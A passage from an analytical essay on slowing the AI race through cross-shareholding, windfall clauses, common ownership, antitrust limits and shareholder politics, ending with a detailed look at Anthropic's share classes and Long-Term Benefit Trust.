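With μ = 1, safety is 0.5 without a swap, 0.75 when the owners swap a quarter, and 1 when they swap a third. The owners don't have to become indifferent about who wins, because they also want to avoid a disaster.

The effect is weaker if the companies hold the shares themselves, because part of what each company pays out comes back to it through its stake in the other. A rival's win is then worth k times as much to a company as its own, so e = 1 − k, and complete safety requires each company to own half of the other. The table shows average safety for two companies when μ = 1.

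| Fraction swapped | Owners swap, capabilities unknown | Companies hold each other's shares, capabilities unknown | Owners swap, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| A quarter | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| A third | 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Half | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this model, owners have a good reason to accept the swap. Both companies are equally likely to win, so swapping shares costs the owners nothing on average, and when they swap a third, the extra safety raises their expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5. The swap also meets the compliance condition without inspectors or fines. In practice, the owners of the leading company would demand more than one share for each of theirs.

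Some of this sharing already exists, but only in one direction. Alphabet owns 13.4% of Anthropic. If they were the only two teams, with μ = 1, that stake would raise Alphabet's safety to about 0.56 and Anthropic's to 0.54, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to about 45%. Among five equal companies, the swap would have to be much larger. Each company's owners would have to give about 19% of it to the owners of each of the other four and keep only 24%, which is close to a full merger.

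These results hold only if the people who choose the safety level own the swapped shares and care only about money. Shares in a rival don't give a founder control over the technology. If that control is half of what the founder values in winning, swapping a third of the shares raises safety only to 0.625. Founders with special voting shares could at least swap profits without giving up control of their companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, could exchange a third of their ordinary stock for OpenAI's and still run Anthropic.

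The model also assumes that a disaster destroys everything the teams could win, and that the teams know how likely a disaster is. Leaders who think the danger is slight have less reason to slow down, however large their stakes in rival companies. Leaders also have less reason to slow down to avoid accidents that would hurt the public but leave the companies profitable, because cross-shareholding gives owners a reason to care about their rivals' losses but not the public's.

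Finally, teams choose their level of safety once, and can't respond to what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that can stop at any time. When the risk is high relative to profits, each prefers to stop only if its rivals stop too. If the companies can't reliably observe whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first. Companies that own shares in each other might therefore still need a way to check what the others are doing.

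### How much of the speed comes from wanting to win?

Sharing profits can make companies more careful only if competition for those profits is an important reason why they hurry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure this with a model of three labs. The labs start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab wants a commercial prize for arriving early and ignores the losses that its speed might impose on the others.

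In Gan's model, the racing labs take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their combined payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. The gap in risk has two causes, and one is the contest for the prize. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap, but removing it second closes less. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if racing carries a 25% risk instead.

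Owners with equal stakes in all three labs would want to maximise the same combined payoff as the common rule, so they should choose the slow pace if they also ran the labs. But the model is weak evidence of how large the effect would be. Its 75% risk comes from a hypothetical scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race as fast as the scenario assumes. The model therefore shows how much of the speed the prize could explain if those assumptions are right.

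Companies may also slow down without sharing profits if they think the risk of disaster is high enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that adjust their speeds over time. When the risk of disaster is low, they race. When it is high, they can sustain a slower pace together, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either outcome is possible. Sharing profits would make being ahead less valuable, so it might move companies from racing to caution in that middle range.

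An experiment with human players gives some support to the idea that people take risks because they fear losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Players in a simplified game are in a very different position from an AI company's board, but the result is consistent with fear of losing mattering as well as people's general appetite for risk. A useful follow-up would give each player part of the opponent's winnings.

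### The windfall clause

Companies could also make winning less valuable by promising to give some of the profits away. Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* page, and O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, developed it. A company that signs makes a binding promise to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They suggest these rates as an illustration:

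| Annual profit before tax, as a percentage of gross world product | Donation from profits in this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would donate about a tenth of them. Gross world product is now very roughly $120 trillion, so the 20% donation rate would start at annual profits of about $1.2 trillion, more than Anthropic's market value. The paper found no company in history that had reached that bracket.

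The promise costs a company little if such profits are unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but the promise costs it about $650 million today, given the low odds and a discount rate of 10% a year. That is about 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015.

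The cost of the promise rises quickly as the prospect of those profits gets closer. By the same method, the promise would cost about $170 billion if there were a 10% chance of the profits starting in ten years. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that companies would become less willing to sign once they saw a clear path to a windfall. AI companies' current valuations suggest that investors already think very large profits are a serious possibility, so the cheapest time to sign has probably passed.

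Companies would get some benefits immediately. According to the paper, a signatory should gain goodwill with customers and find it easier to recruit staff who want their work to benefit society. The paper cites a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. But a promise about remote profits seems unlikely to persuade AI researchers to take a pay cut anywhere near that large. A political benefit is more plausible. A government has less reason to seize or heavily tax a company that has already promised to share its windfall, and other countries that expect some of the money might object if it tried.

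### When would companies sign?

O’Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread wealth. The argument that the clause could also make AI safer comes from Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, who add it to the racing model. The winner donates a fraction τ of its prize. Let v be the value that a company places on a donated dollar, compared with a dollar it keeps. The paper uses 1 − v, which it calls donation enmity. The loser also values the winner's donations, so losing hurts less, and enmity falls to

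e′ = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ + τ × v)

If companies place no value on the donations, v is 0 and e′ equals e, so the race stays just as dangerous even though the winner gives up money. If v is above 0 and companies pledge everything, e′ falls to 0. They all then choose complete safety, because the same good causes get the money whoever wins.

In the earlier example with two teams and a 50% chance of disaster, each company expects a payoff of 0.25 without the clause. With a full pledge and no risk of disaster, it is certain to get v, the value it places on a donated dollar. It should therefore sign if it values a donated dollar at 25 cents or more. In a milder race, which Bova and colleagues treat as typical (μ = 2, e = 0.5), it would need to value a donated dollar at about 58 cents.

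The result is encouraging because companies are most willing to sign when the race is most dangerous. Adding competitors also makes them more willing. So does the prospect that everyone will learn who is ahead, because it generally makes the race more dangerous. In the first example, this prospect lowers the minimum from 25 cents to 17.

The clause that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched would improve safety much less than a full pledge. If the winner donates a tenth of its profits and companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents, safety in the first example rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. A pledge of half would raise it to 0.80. A clause that mainly spreads wealth can therefore be far too small to change how companies race.

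Unlike a cash buyout, a windfall clause might appeal more to founders than to investors. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth anyway, while a pension fund that owns AI shares may place almost no value on the company's donations.

### Would they keep the promise?

A company might sign while the outcome is uncertain and regret it after taking the lead. Bova and colleagues therefore compare a clause signed before anyone knows who is ahead with one signed after the leader is known. They find that companies are often more willing to sign the later one. For example, a leader that would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5, and values a donated dollar at 60 cents, could make the race completely safe by pledging 62.5% of its prize. This would raise the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75.

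Bova and colleagues are too optimistic about companies with a long lead when they conclude that companies would have no incentive to leave an early clause midway through the race. A company that is far enough ahead can be safe without the clause, so the donations are mostly a cost to it. In the paper's typical race, a leader that had pledged everything and valued a donated dollar at 60 cents would prefer to have no clause about 72% of the time. In the more dangerous example, that falls to 16%. The promise is therefore most likely to break when it is least needed for safety, which is a bigger problem for people who expect the donations than for those worried about disaster.

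O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause would bind a company under American contract law, so courts could enforce it against an unwilling company. Shareholders would also struggle to overturn it in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, because courts there should judge its cost as of the time of signing. But a company with trillions of dollars and the best AI might find loopholes, bribe officials or outmatch its opponents in court. One remedy O'Keefe and colleagues suggest is to give the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in the lawsuit.

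### Objections about investors and chief executives

Investors might prefer companies that haven't signed, since those could pay higher returns. The more responsible companies would then find it harder to raise money and might lose the race. Bova and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a clause that takes effect only when every competitor has signed. A company then risks nothing by signing first, but any one rival can block the arrangement by refusing to sign, and someone can start a new company later without signing.

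O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the donations in shares, and letting companies raise money by selling new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. The prior claim would protect new investors but weaken the promise to donate. If a company doubled its shares and exempted all the new ones, the clause would cover only about half its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if perverse incentives turn out to be unavoidable.

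The forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that chief executives would race harder if they could choose where the donated profits went. In an example from the discussion below it, a chief executive who owns 10% of a company receives 10% of its profits if there is no windfall clause. If the company gives half its profits away, they receive 5% but also direct the 50% that goes to charity. Many technology leaders have strong political interests and might prefer that.

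This would increase enmity in the racing model. Suppose the chief executive values each dollar they direct as much as 50 cents of their own. Winning is then worth 30% of the company's profits to them instead of 10%. If a rival's safe win is worth 4% to them in either case, their enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.87. For two such leaders with μ = 1, safety falls from 0.83 to 0.58.

One commenter replied that the original proposals would put the money in a trust outside the company's control. The post's author answered that they knew of no company that had set up such a binding trust, and that managers would probably have a lot of influence over its design. O'Keefe and colleagues consider giving companies some say over the spending to make the clause more attractive, which seems like a mistake if the aim is safety. Naming the same recipients for every company in advance would solve most of the problem,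 although leaders might then be less keen to sign.

The post also considers paying the windfall to investors in all AGI companies. That would be close to cross-shareholding, and the author notes that it would probably violate antitrust law.

### Do shared investors already make companies compete less?

Large funds own shares in most big American companies, including direct competitors. *Common Ownership in America: 1980–2017* (2021), by Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson, estimates how much this overlap would lead a company acting purely for its shareholders to value a dollar of a competitor's profit. For an average pair of companies in the S&P 500 index, the estimate rose from about 20 cents in 1980 to about 70 cents in 2017.

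In the racing model, 70 cents corresponds to an enmity of 0.3, which is low enough for two companies with μ = 1 to choose complete safety. But the 70-cent estimate describes what shareholders would want if they cared only about their portfolios, and managers may act differently.

The best-known evidence that shared owners affect companies' behaviour comes from airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, tracked ticket prices on American routes as the overlap between the airlines' shareholders changed. Some of the changes in overlap came from a merger between two large fund managers, which had little to do with conditions on any particular route. The paper estimated that shared ownership raised fares by 3% to 7%.

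Later researchers have disputed this. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reanalysed the airline data in 2022 and concluded that the correlation came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profits than with companies taking account of their shareholders' other investments.

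Research on medicines may be more relevant to an AI race because it concerns whether companies enter a market at all. Melissa Newham, Jo Seldeslachts and Albert Banal-Estañol found that generic drug makers were less likely to enter a market when they shared more investors with the company selling the original drug. None of these studies measured safety, but together they suggest that shared investors may reduce competition in some industries. The effect is uncertain and probably much weaker than the investors' financial interests alone would predict.

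### The antitrust obstacle

Cross-shareholding would make companies safer by making them compete less, and antitrust law exists largely to protect competition. In the United States, the Clayton Act bans purchases of shares that may substantially reduce competition, and the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two leading AI companies swapped a third of their shares, the deal would almost certainly be challenged. Regulators would have reason for concern, because owners who profit from both companies also have less reason to cut prices or improve products.

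A windfall clause is easier to defend because each company still sets its own prices and keeps competing for customers. But O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a public fund could face antitrust scrutiny if it bought and actively managed large stakes in competing AI companies.

In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over a less formal kind of cooperation than profit sharing, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating the pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026)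 says the alleged victims are paying subscribers.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls it a ruse. The suspicion is understandable, since an agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies' profits as well as the public.

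An antitrust exemption may not be necessary for every kind of safety work. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the debate suggests. That may help companies that want to share test results or security methods. A joint limit on the speed of AI development is a much harder case, because it directly restricts what customers can buy. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. According to Gan, it provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI.

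### Can investors who own several AI companies slow them down?

Funds and technology companies with stakes in several AI developers have a financial reason to prefer a slower and safer race, unless they earn more by selling the developers chips or computing power. But they can't outvote the founders who control most of these companies, or the foundation that controls OpenAI.

Investors have more influence when a company needs their money. When OpenAI had difficulty raising $20 billion this autumn, its backers, some of whom also own shares in Anthropic, had a chance to ask for conditions. They could have demanded that OpenAI allow outside testing or delay releasing a dangerous model. But an investor who makes such demands alone may lose the deal to one who asks for less.

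If several investors made the same demands together, they would risk an antitrust case of their own. In 2024 Texas and other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production, partly in pursuit of climate goals. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in 2025. Investors who used shares in competing AI companies to limit the production of AI models for safety reasons could face a similar accusation. The Clayton Act protects investors who buy shares solely as an investment, but they can lose this protection if they use the shares to reduce competition.

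Investors can, with less legal risk, ask the government to impose the same safety rules on every company. American antitrust law generally protects lobbying, even when competitors do it together and would profit from the result. Investors with shares in all the leading companies have a financial reason to lobby for such rules, though they may not recognize it or act on it.

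## Do people who own shares support different policies?

Bostrom hopes that influential shareholders would protect AI companies from seizure. Shareholders lose money if a government seizes their company, but also if it imposes a costly safety rule. Owning shares might therefore make people defend property rights, which would help a government keep its promises to the companies. It might also make them oppose safety rules, which would make it harder to hold the companies to their side of the bargain. Studies of elections, banking and overseas trade give some idea of how strong each effect might be.

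### What happened when researchers gave voters shares

People who own shares tend to be richer and older than people who don't, so a difference in their opinions is weak evidence that owning shares caused it. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, avoided this problem by handing out financial assets at random before Israel's March 2015 election.

The researchers recruited 1,345 Jewish Israelis who had voted before. They offered 1,036 of them assets worth $50 or $100 and kept the other 309 as a control group. Most of the assets tracked an Israeli or Palestinian bank, telephone company or stock index. Each week, participants with assets could trade up to a tenth of their holding, and they lost that tenth if they didn't enter a decision. The researchers asked political questions in separate surveys so that participants wouldn't connect them with the investments. This seems to have worked,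 since only eight people mentioned politics when asked what researchers could learn from the study.

Parties that wanted to restart peace talks with the Palestinians won 30.9% of the votes in the group offered assets and 24.8% in the control group. Parties sceptical of talks won 31.2% in the group offered assets and 35.8% in the control group, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. A year later, Jha and Shayo surveyed 943 of the participants again. Those who had been offered assets were still about five percentage points more likely than the control group to say they would vote for a party that favoured talks.

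The participants don't seem to have been voting for their own profit, although peace talks tend to raise share prices. A third of those offered assets had to cash out before the election, and their votes shifted at least as much as the others'. Assets worth $50 shifted votes almost as much as assets worth $100. Jha and Shayo think that following the market made people more aware of what the conflict cost the country. Compared with participants without assets, those with assets expected a peace deal to do more for Israel's economy, but not for their own finances. Jha and Shayo acknowledge that larger stakes might still have given them a selfish motive.

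The result gives some support to Bostrom's hope that foreign shareholders would be less eager to race against an American AI company. However, owning Israeli assets changed people's views about as much as owning Palestinian ones, so a stake in the other side's economy wasn't necessary. Chinese investors might therefore become just as wary of conflict by owning Chinese shares, although the comparison is less clear because Israeli shares performed better during the study. Jewish settlers in the West Bank, who had the most to lose from a peace deal, showed no sign of voting differently. Officials who see AI mainly as a matter of national survival may be similarly hard to influence.

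### Do shareholders oppose regulation?

The Israeli participants barely changed their views on economic policy. In *How do Markets Shape Preferences?*, Margalit and Shayo (2017) found a clearer change in England. They assigned 1,560 people to invest £50 each in company shares for six weeks around the June 2016 Brexit referendum. A smaller group traded the same shares with pretend money, and another invested real money in assets tied to the ratings of American baseball teams.

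People who traded real shares moved to the right on questions such as whether those who don't get ahead have only themselves to blame. The shift equalled 11% to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. Trading with pretend money or on baseball had no clear effect. According to VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, which summarises the published study, the shift had largely lasted a year later.

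The investors also became less favourable to market regulation, by 17% to 21% of the gap between the parties, although this estimate is less certain. Three of the four questions used were about taxes and tax avoidance, and the fourth was about limiting pay in finance. The answers don't show how the investors view safety rules, since someone can oppose a tax on share profits and still want companies to test dangerous products.

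Investors were more willing to let people put their National Insurance contributions, which help pay for state pensions, into the stock market. After the six weeks, 31.7% of those offered assets supported this, compared with 24.2% of the control group. About a third of both groups had supported it at the start, so investing mainly kept people from losing confidence in the market during a turbulent summer. This is some evidence that small investors stay loyal to financial institutions under stress, as open global investment requires.

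American attitudes after the 2008 financial crisis allow a more direct comparison of the two effects. Congress first voted to rescue the banks with up to $700 billion, which protected the value of shares. It later passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which put restrictions on financial companies to make another crisis less likely. *The Financialization of Policy Preferences* (Pagliari, Phillips and Young, 2020) used a large 2010 survey to compare shareholders with other people, allowing for differences in income, education, party and other factors.

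Shareholders had about 24% higher odds of supporting the rescue and 10% lower odds of supporting Dodd-Frank. If 65% of people without shares supported Dodd-Frank, about 63% of shareholders would have. The effect on support for regulation was therefore small, and the researchers found no clear effect among working-class shareholders. In 2014 shareholders were again slightly less keen on strict financial regulation. Pagliari and colleagues describe the effect as about half that of working in finance, though one of their tables implies it was closer to a third.

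These differences might reflect the kind of person who buys shares. To check whether shareholders were just more conservative, Pagliari and colleagues looked at their views on other disputed policies, including a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Shareholders were no less likely to support the bill than similar people without shares. This is encouraging because the bill, like AI safety rules, would have imposed costs on companies to protect everyone else. But AI companies and their suppliers now make up a large part of the American stock market, so investors might see strict AI rules as a greater threat to their savings.

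A fall in asset prices could turn investors against the government that caused it. During the First World War, the US government sold Liberty Bonds to millions of households. In 1920 the bonds lost value as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates to control inflation. Hilt and Rahn found in *Financial Asset Ownership and Political Partisanship* that counties where more people owned the bonds turned against the Democrats, who held the presidency when the bonds lost value, in the elections of 1920 and 1924. To separate the effect of the bonds from other differences between counties, they used the influenza epidemic of 1918, which had disrupted bond sales more in some places than in others. A president who halts AI training and sends share prices down might similarly lose investors' votes, even if the halt was a good idea.

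### What politicians do when they own shares

*Financial Asset Holdings and Political Attitudes* (Jha, 2015) argues that share ownership helped the English Parliament win its struggle with the king in the seventeenth century. The first English joint-stock companies let people who weren't merchants invest in overseas trade. The Crown could make demands on this trade much more freely than on property at home, and any revenue it took left less for the shareholders.

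Kinni (2015), in *How Financial Innovation Helped Start the English Civil War*, reports that 23% of members of Parliament between 1575 and 1630 invested in these companies. Overseas customs duties rose from 5.2% of the Crown's revenue in 1552 to 52.5% in 1642.

Jha collected data from 1,842 biographies of members. To separate the effect of owning shares from the views of people who chose to buy them, the study used the timing of share sales. Some members became legally able to sign share contracts just as companies were offering shares, while others missed the chance. Investing made a member about 20 percentage points more likely to support parliamentary supremacy, according to Kinni's interview with Jha. Investing won over moderates who had no previous interest in trade, which helped give reformers a broad majority.

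This is good evidence for Bostrom's mechanism, since politicians with money at stake resisted a ruler's claims on their companies. But they did so by taking power away from the executive, and a safety regime needs an executive that can stop a dangerous release. A law that prevents a president from interfering with an AI company could block a justified halt in training as well as a seizure. The English dispute also ended in a civil war that killed about 200,000 people, so a powerful group of shareholders doesn't guarantee a peaceful settlement.

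Jha gave Kinni a more peaceful example from nineteenth-century Japan, where the government gave samurai bonds in exchange for their feudal rights. Some of the samurai most likely to resist reform became bankers instead. This is more like buying out the owners of AI companies than selling shares to the public. The exchange didn't win over every samurai. The government made it compulsory in 1876, and the largest samurai rebellion began the following year.

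Peterson and Grose (2020) studied members of the US House of Representatives who owned shares in companies affected by their votes. They examined two votes to loosen financial regulation, two on the bank rescue and one on rescuing the car industry. On four of the five, members largely voted in line with their financial interests, according to Science Codex's *Study suggests financial holdings influenced key votes for house lawmakers*.

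Some of the bills that benefited shareholders rescued companies and others loosened the rules on them, so both political effects of ownership appear in these votes. A member of Congress who owns AI shares might therefore oppose confiscating an AI company but also oppose delaying its next model.

The evidence from Congress is mostly correlational. Members might buy bank shares because they already believe banks are important, or because they represent a district with many bankers. Peterson and Grose also mention a 1983 study by Welch and Peters that found no direct link between members' agricultural holdings and their votes on farming. But International Business Times reports an estimate that representatives were almost 60% more likely to vote for government intervention if the 2008 crisis had affected their wealth.

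Politicians with money across the whole stock market might also be more careful about risks to the economy. In August 2011 Congress had to raise the legal limit on government debt to avoid a possible default. Grose found that risk-averse members with more money in shares were more likely to vote for the increase, presumably because they feared a crash (Good Authority describes the study). An AI accident that damaged the whole economy would also hurt politicians with diversified investments, which gives them some reason to support safety rules. A politician with most of their money in one AI company has more to lose from such rules.

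Peterson suggests that members of Congress put their money in mutual funds or a blind trust, which a trustee manages without telling the owner what it holds. Either would weaken members' incentive to protect a particular AI company from safety rules or seizure.

### Do local partners protect foreign companies?

Bostrom models elite shareholders in AI companies on local co-investors, who are supposed to protect foreign companies, but he cites no evidence that they do. A powerful family would plausibly protect its own investment, but Indonesia's experience suggests that the protection can disappear when the family loses power.

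In the 1990s several foreign companies built power stations in Indonesia with relatives or associates of President Suharto as partners. After Suharto fell in 1998, these partners became a liability. The state electricity company sued to cancel its contract with Paiton, one of the largest projects, alleging corruption. It later dropped the case and negotiated a much lower price for the electricity. Similarly, *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (Raymond Fisman, 2001) found that Indonesian companies with close ties to Suharto lost more of their value than other companies when rumours spread that he was ill.

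A frontier AI company whose main political allies all belong to one party could have the same problem after an election. Shareholders from both parties and many countries would be safer allies. But spreading the same number of shares over more people gives each of them less to lose and less reason to fight.

### Is a small stake enough to change someone's mind?

A hypothetical two-person household has $100,000 in retirement funds, 5% of which is in AI companies. If a safety regime reduces the value of those companies by 8%, as in the first worked example, the household loses $400.

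The regime also makes both people slightly less likely to die in an AI catastrophe. If they value their lives at $13 million each, roughly the figure US regulators use, they gain overall when

2 × d × $13 million > $400

where d is the reduction in each person's risk of death. The regime therefore needs to reduce it by only about 1 in 65,000. That is roughly an American's risk of dying on the roads over seven weeks.

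A political donor with $10 million in AI shares would lose $800,000. By the same method, the regime would be worth that loss to the donor only if it cut their own risk of death by more than 6 percentage points. That threshold probably overstates the donor's opposition, since someone that rich would presumably pay more than average to stay alive.

The household also has little reason to defend the companies from seizure. Suppose AI companies are worth $5 trillion, and the government takes them without compensation and divides the shares equally among 340 million Americans. The household would lose its $5,000 of shares but receive about $29,400 of new ones. It would lose overall only if the seizure also reduced the value of its other $95,000 of investments by more than a quarter. Most households own less than the average amount of shares, so most would be in a similar position.

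Selling small stakes to many people therefore gives them little financial reason to protect AI companies or oppose safety rules. Large shareholders, on whom Bostrom's mechanism mainly depends, have a stronger reason to do both.

People don't always make this kind of calculation, though. A household that thinks AI is harmless will notice only the $400 loss. In the experiments in Israel and England, an investment of about $50 or £50 could change people's political views, even though it gave them almost no financial reason to do so. But those participants had to make an investment decision every week. Someone who owns AI shares through an index fund or a public wealth fund may hardly think about them.

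## Can company structure protect safety decisions from the profit motive?

If shareholders tend to resist costly safety rules, a company could sell them a claim on its profits without giving them a say in its decisions. Shareholders who disliked a delayed release then couldn't prevent it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried versions of this. They have also given a separate body, a trust at Anthropic and a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI, the power to choose directors, in the hope that those directors will protect the company's mission.

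### Profits without votes

Suppose the people who control a company own a fraction a of its shares. A safety measure that costs the company C costs them a × C, so they will adopt it if

B > a × C

where B is what preventing the harm is worth to them personally. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, so a delay that costs it $10 billion costs them $1 billion between them. Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% of their shares and still keep their say over the controlling vote. The same delay would then cost them only $20 million.

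Founders with a small stake, such as 0.2% of the company, would give up little money by being cautious, but they would also lose relatively little if they released a model that bankrupted the company. Separating votes from profits therefore helps only if the people with the votes care a lot about preventing harm and judge the danger well.

Investors have largely accepted such arrangements and don't insist on votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4. This doesn't show that founder control raises returns, because the founders of the most sought-after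 companies are in the best position to demand it.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic describes its structure as "novel" in the November prospectus. Two of the five classes consist of a single share.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
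| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Staff other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Selling more Class A shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1%. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. A dispute between founders over whether to sell the company, for instance, could leave the decision to ordinary shareholders. The founders' share disappears if the number of founders in their joint company, originally seven, stays below three for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which would slow down any investor who tried to take control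 of the board.

Class N keeps the companies that sell Anthropic computing power out of the general vote, but they still have influence through their contracts. Zinner points out that the contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, though there is no evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

The general vote elects three directors, so in practice the founders choose them. The trust has elected the other four since February 2026. One of those four seats needs additional approval, according to Zinner, so the trust may be able to fill only three on its own.

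Even the trust's majority depends on the trust filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the directors as of early October. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, but the directors it had chosen could not outvote the others.

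### Who can overrule the trust?

People have doubted the trust's independence for years. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details.

The Harvard law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter think investors' power to end the trust is an advantage. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes their study of the only three companies that have let guardians of a mission override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. Those directors chose their own successors, and Unilever couldn't easily remove them. In 2021 they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of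 its Israeli partner. Boycotts followed, seven American states sold holdings in Unilever, and Unilever's share price fell by more than a fifth in six months. Unilever then gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent. It later spun off its ice cream business.

Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians with unchecked power can harm both the investors and the mission. At Anthropic, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove its directors. Fried expected this threat to make the trustees back off if investors strongly disliked their plans. That might be good for investors, but trustees who back off whenever a decision becomes expensive would protect only the safety measures that cost little. The evidence is also thin, since it covers only three companies and one of the cases is an ice cream boycott.

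Gioino's article appeared in June, before Anthropic disclosed the founders' special share. Because of that share, outside holders can't win any vote that requires a majority of the general vote unless the founders agree. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Overruling the trust is presumably one of the limited matters on which the employees' Class E shares vote. The pre-listing charter that loops examined had no provision for shareholders to override the trust. It allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

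The trust therefore has better protection against outside investors than against the founders. If its directors tried to dismiss Amodei over a dangerous release, the founders would need the staff's support to overrule the trust. They might well get it, because most of the staff's wealth is in Anthropic stock and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023.

The founders also have some influence over who the trustees are. They helped select the first ones. The current trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely, but they must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, so advance notice gives the founders a chance to object, though not a veto.

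### Do the trustees have a duty to stop a dangerous model?

The trustees don't appear to have a specific duty to prevent unsafe releases. Anthropic says the trust is meant to help ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors. A trustee who thought a model was dangerous would have to persuade colleagues to replace some of the directors, and the new board would then have to order the chief executive to hold the model back. This might work for a disagreement that lasts months, but it may be too slow to stop a release planned for next week.

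Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members seem to bear this out. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. All four are distinguished and have no financial interest in the company, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

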